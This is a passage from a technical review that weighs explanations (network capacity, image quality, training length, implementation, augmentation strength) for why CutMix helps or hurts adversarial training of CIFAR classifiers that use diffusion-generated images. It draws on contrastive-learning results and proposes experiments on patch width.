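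Gowal and colleagues' reasoning about limited capacity implies that CutMix should do more harm when the images it alters are more realistic. The small network's results at 8/255 fit this prediction. CutMix changed its robust accuracy by 0.00 points with DDPM images, −0.54 with EDM images and −0.99 with external photographs. This is weak evidence, since it consists of only three results from two code bases.

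Gowal and colleagues also found that network size matters less as the generated images approach the real distribution. DeepMind's large network beat its small one by 2.85 points with a million DDPM images, while the gap between Wang and colleagues' large and small networks was 2.19 points with a million EDM images. The smaller gap fits this finding, although the two teams' recipes differ in other ways.

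### Quality of the generated images

Better images might also reduce the need for augmentation, even when network capacity is not a limit. Under the ℓ2 limit, CutMix added less to external photographs than to DDPM images on both networks (0.88 points against 1.32, and 1.19 against 2.07). On CIFAR-100, where the DDPM images had lower quality, a larger share of CutMix's gain remained than on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

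The large network at 8/255 is an exception, since CutMix added 0.68 points with external photographs and 0.62 with DDPM images. Image quality also cannot explain why the ℓ2 and 8/255 results differ, because both used the same DDPM images. No one has varied the generator while keeping the rest of a CutMix recipe fixed, so any effect of quality cannot be separated from the effects of the number of images, the source of the labels and, in Wang and colleagues' case, the code.

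The ℓ2 results may differ because training against a weaker attack is closer to ordinary training, for which Yun and colleagues designed CutMix. One could test this by lowering the per-pixel limit from 8/255 to 4/255 and then 2/255, with the same network and images. If this explanation is right, CutMix's gain should grow as the limit shrinks.

### Training length

Training length affects comparisons between papers more than comparisons within them. On the original images, CutMix gained much of its advantage late in training. Wang and colleagues trained their CutMix model on about 20 million images, counting repeats, while Rebuffi and colleagues used about 40 million. Since CutMix makes images harder to fit, Wang and colleagues' shorter run may have put it at a disadvantage.

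Wang and colleagues' pad-and-crop models trained on 20 million images kept improving well beyond 400 epochs, which makes it more plausible that 400 epochs were too few for CutMix. But the total number of images cannot be the whole explanation, because Rebuffi and colleagues trained the small network on twice as many and still found no gain at 8/255.

Their ℓ2, CIFAR-100 and 8/255 models with DDPM images all followed the same stated schedule, so training length cannot explain the differences between those settings. Training length may explain part of the gap between 0.00 and −0.54, and it certainly inflates the lead of the largest generated-image recipes over CutMix.

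### Implementation and test attacks

A faulty implementation of CutMix could explain why it did worse in Wang and colleagues' test, but the other four augmentations did not help either. Implementation could be the main cause only if Cutout, AutoAugment, RandAugment and IDBH were all badly implemented or tuned too. Cutout only blanks out a square, so there is little to get wrong apart from the square's size.

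Differences in code also cannot explain the spread in DeepMind's results, because the gains ranged from zero to 2.07 points within a single code base. Huang and colleagues compared pasting before and after the attack, but their comparison does not help explain the spread because it used only the original images.

The choice of test attack makes a smaller difference. AA+MT and AutoAttack give nearly the same results on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, CutMix's gains with DDPM images are slightly smaller under AutoAttack, so the shares in the table are probably somewhat too high there. Testing with untargeted PGD alone would have overstated CutMix's gain with DDPM images, but CutMix lost accuracy with EDM images even under PGD.

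### Contrastive learning: more data, weaker augmentation

Another explanation is that the augmentations were too strong for the enlarged data sets. The best evidence for this comes from training without attacks. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Do Generated Data Always Help Contrastive Learning?*, studied contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels. The network learns to give two augmented versions of the same image similar internal features, and to give different images dissimilar ones. The researchers then measure the quality of the features by training a linear classifier on them with labelled images.

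Adding a million DDPM images to CIFAR-10 lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91.33% to 90.27%. Using images from a better diffusion model, STF, put accuracy only 0.02 points above the original 91.33%. Yifei Wang and colleagues then varied the strength of the random crop, which cuts out part of an image and enlarges it to full size. They did this by changing the smallest share of the image that a crop may keep, so a higher minimum means weaker augmentation.

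| Training images | Best minimum crop size |
|---|---|
| 25,000 real | 2% of the image |
| 50,000 real | 8% |
| 50,000 real and 100,000 generated | 20% |
| 50,000 real and 1 million generated | 30% |

The best augmentation became weaker as the number of images grew. With a million generated images, weakening the crops and colour changes raised accuracy from 91.35% to 93.21%. Counting each real image ten times alone raised it to 91.92%, and both changes together gave 93.57%.

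The tenfold weighting makes real images a third of the training data (500,000 of 1.5 million), close to the original-to-generated ratio of 0.3 that most adversarial recipes with a million images already use. Those recipes therefore include one of the two adjustments, but they still use augmentation strengths chosen for smaller data sets.

Yifei Wang and colleagues support the pattern with an upper bound on the linear classifier's error:

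error ≤ 8α / λ + 16α + 2(1 − β) · D

Here α is the probability that augmentation turns an image into one of a different class. The connectivity λ measures how much the augmented versions of different images overlap, which helps the network group similar images. β is the share of real images, and D is the distance between the real and generated distributions. Stronger augmentation raises λ, which lowers the bound, but it also raises α, which raises the bound. More images raise λ without changing α.

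Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a small data set strong augmentation gives α = 0.02 and λ = 0.5, while weak augmentation gives α = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. Without the last term, the bound is 0.64 for strong augmentation and 0.96 for weak, so strong augmentation is better. If extra images raise λ to 0.8 for strong augmentation and 0.5 for weak, the bounds become 0.52 and 0.32, and weak augmentation is better. Yifei Wang and colleagues simulated two classes as overlapping clouds of points and also found that the best augmentation strength fell as the amount of data grew.

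The same principle would explain why no other augmentation beat pad-and-crop with a million EDM images. It is also consistent with CutMix helping on CIFAR-100, where data are scarcer. When Yifei Wang and colleagues kept only 500 real images per class of CIFAR-10, as in CIFAR-100, a million generated images raised accuracy from 74.83% to 76.95% even at full augmentation strength. Weaker augmentation and the tenfold weighting together raised it to 79.15%.

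The principle does not explain why CutMix kept nearly all its gain on the large network under the ℓ2 limit, since that network trained on as many images as the others. The bound also leaves out the attack and the network's capacity, which both matter in adversarial training. Li and Spratling found, for example, that the best augmentation strength depends on the size of the network. CutMix also changes the label along with the image, so a patch from another class is not simply an error of the kind that α measures.

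None of the adversarial experiments varies augmentation strength and the number of generated images together. CutMix makes this easy to test because its strength can be adjusted through the patch width. If the pattern from contrastive learning carries over, the best width should shrink as the number of generated images grows, from about 20 pixels with only the original images to perhaps 14 pixels (19% of the image) or 8 pixels (6%). A small patch might then give a small gain in the setting where Wang and colleagues' CutMix lost half a point.
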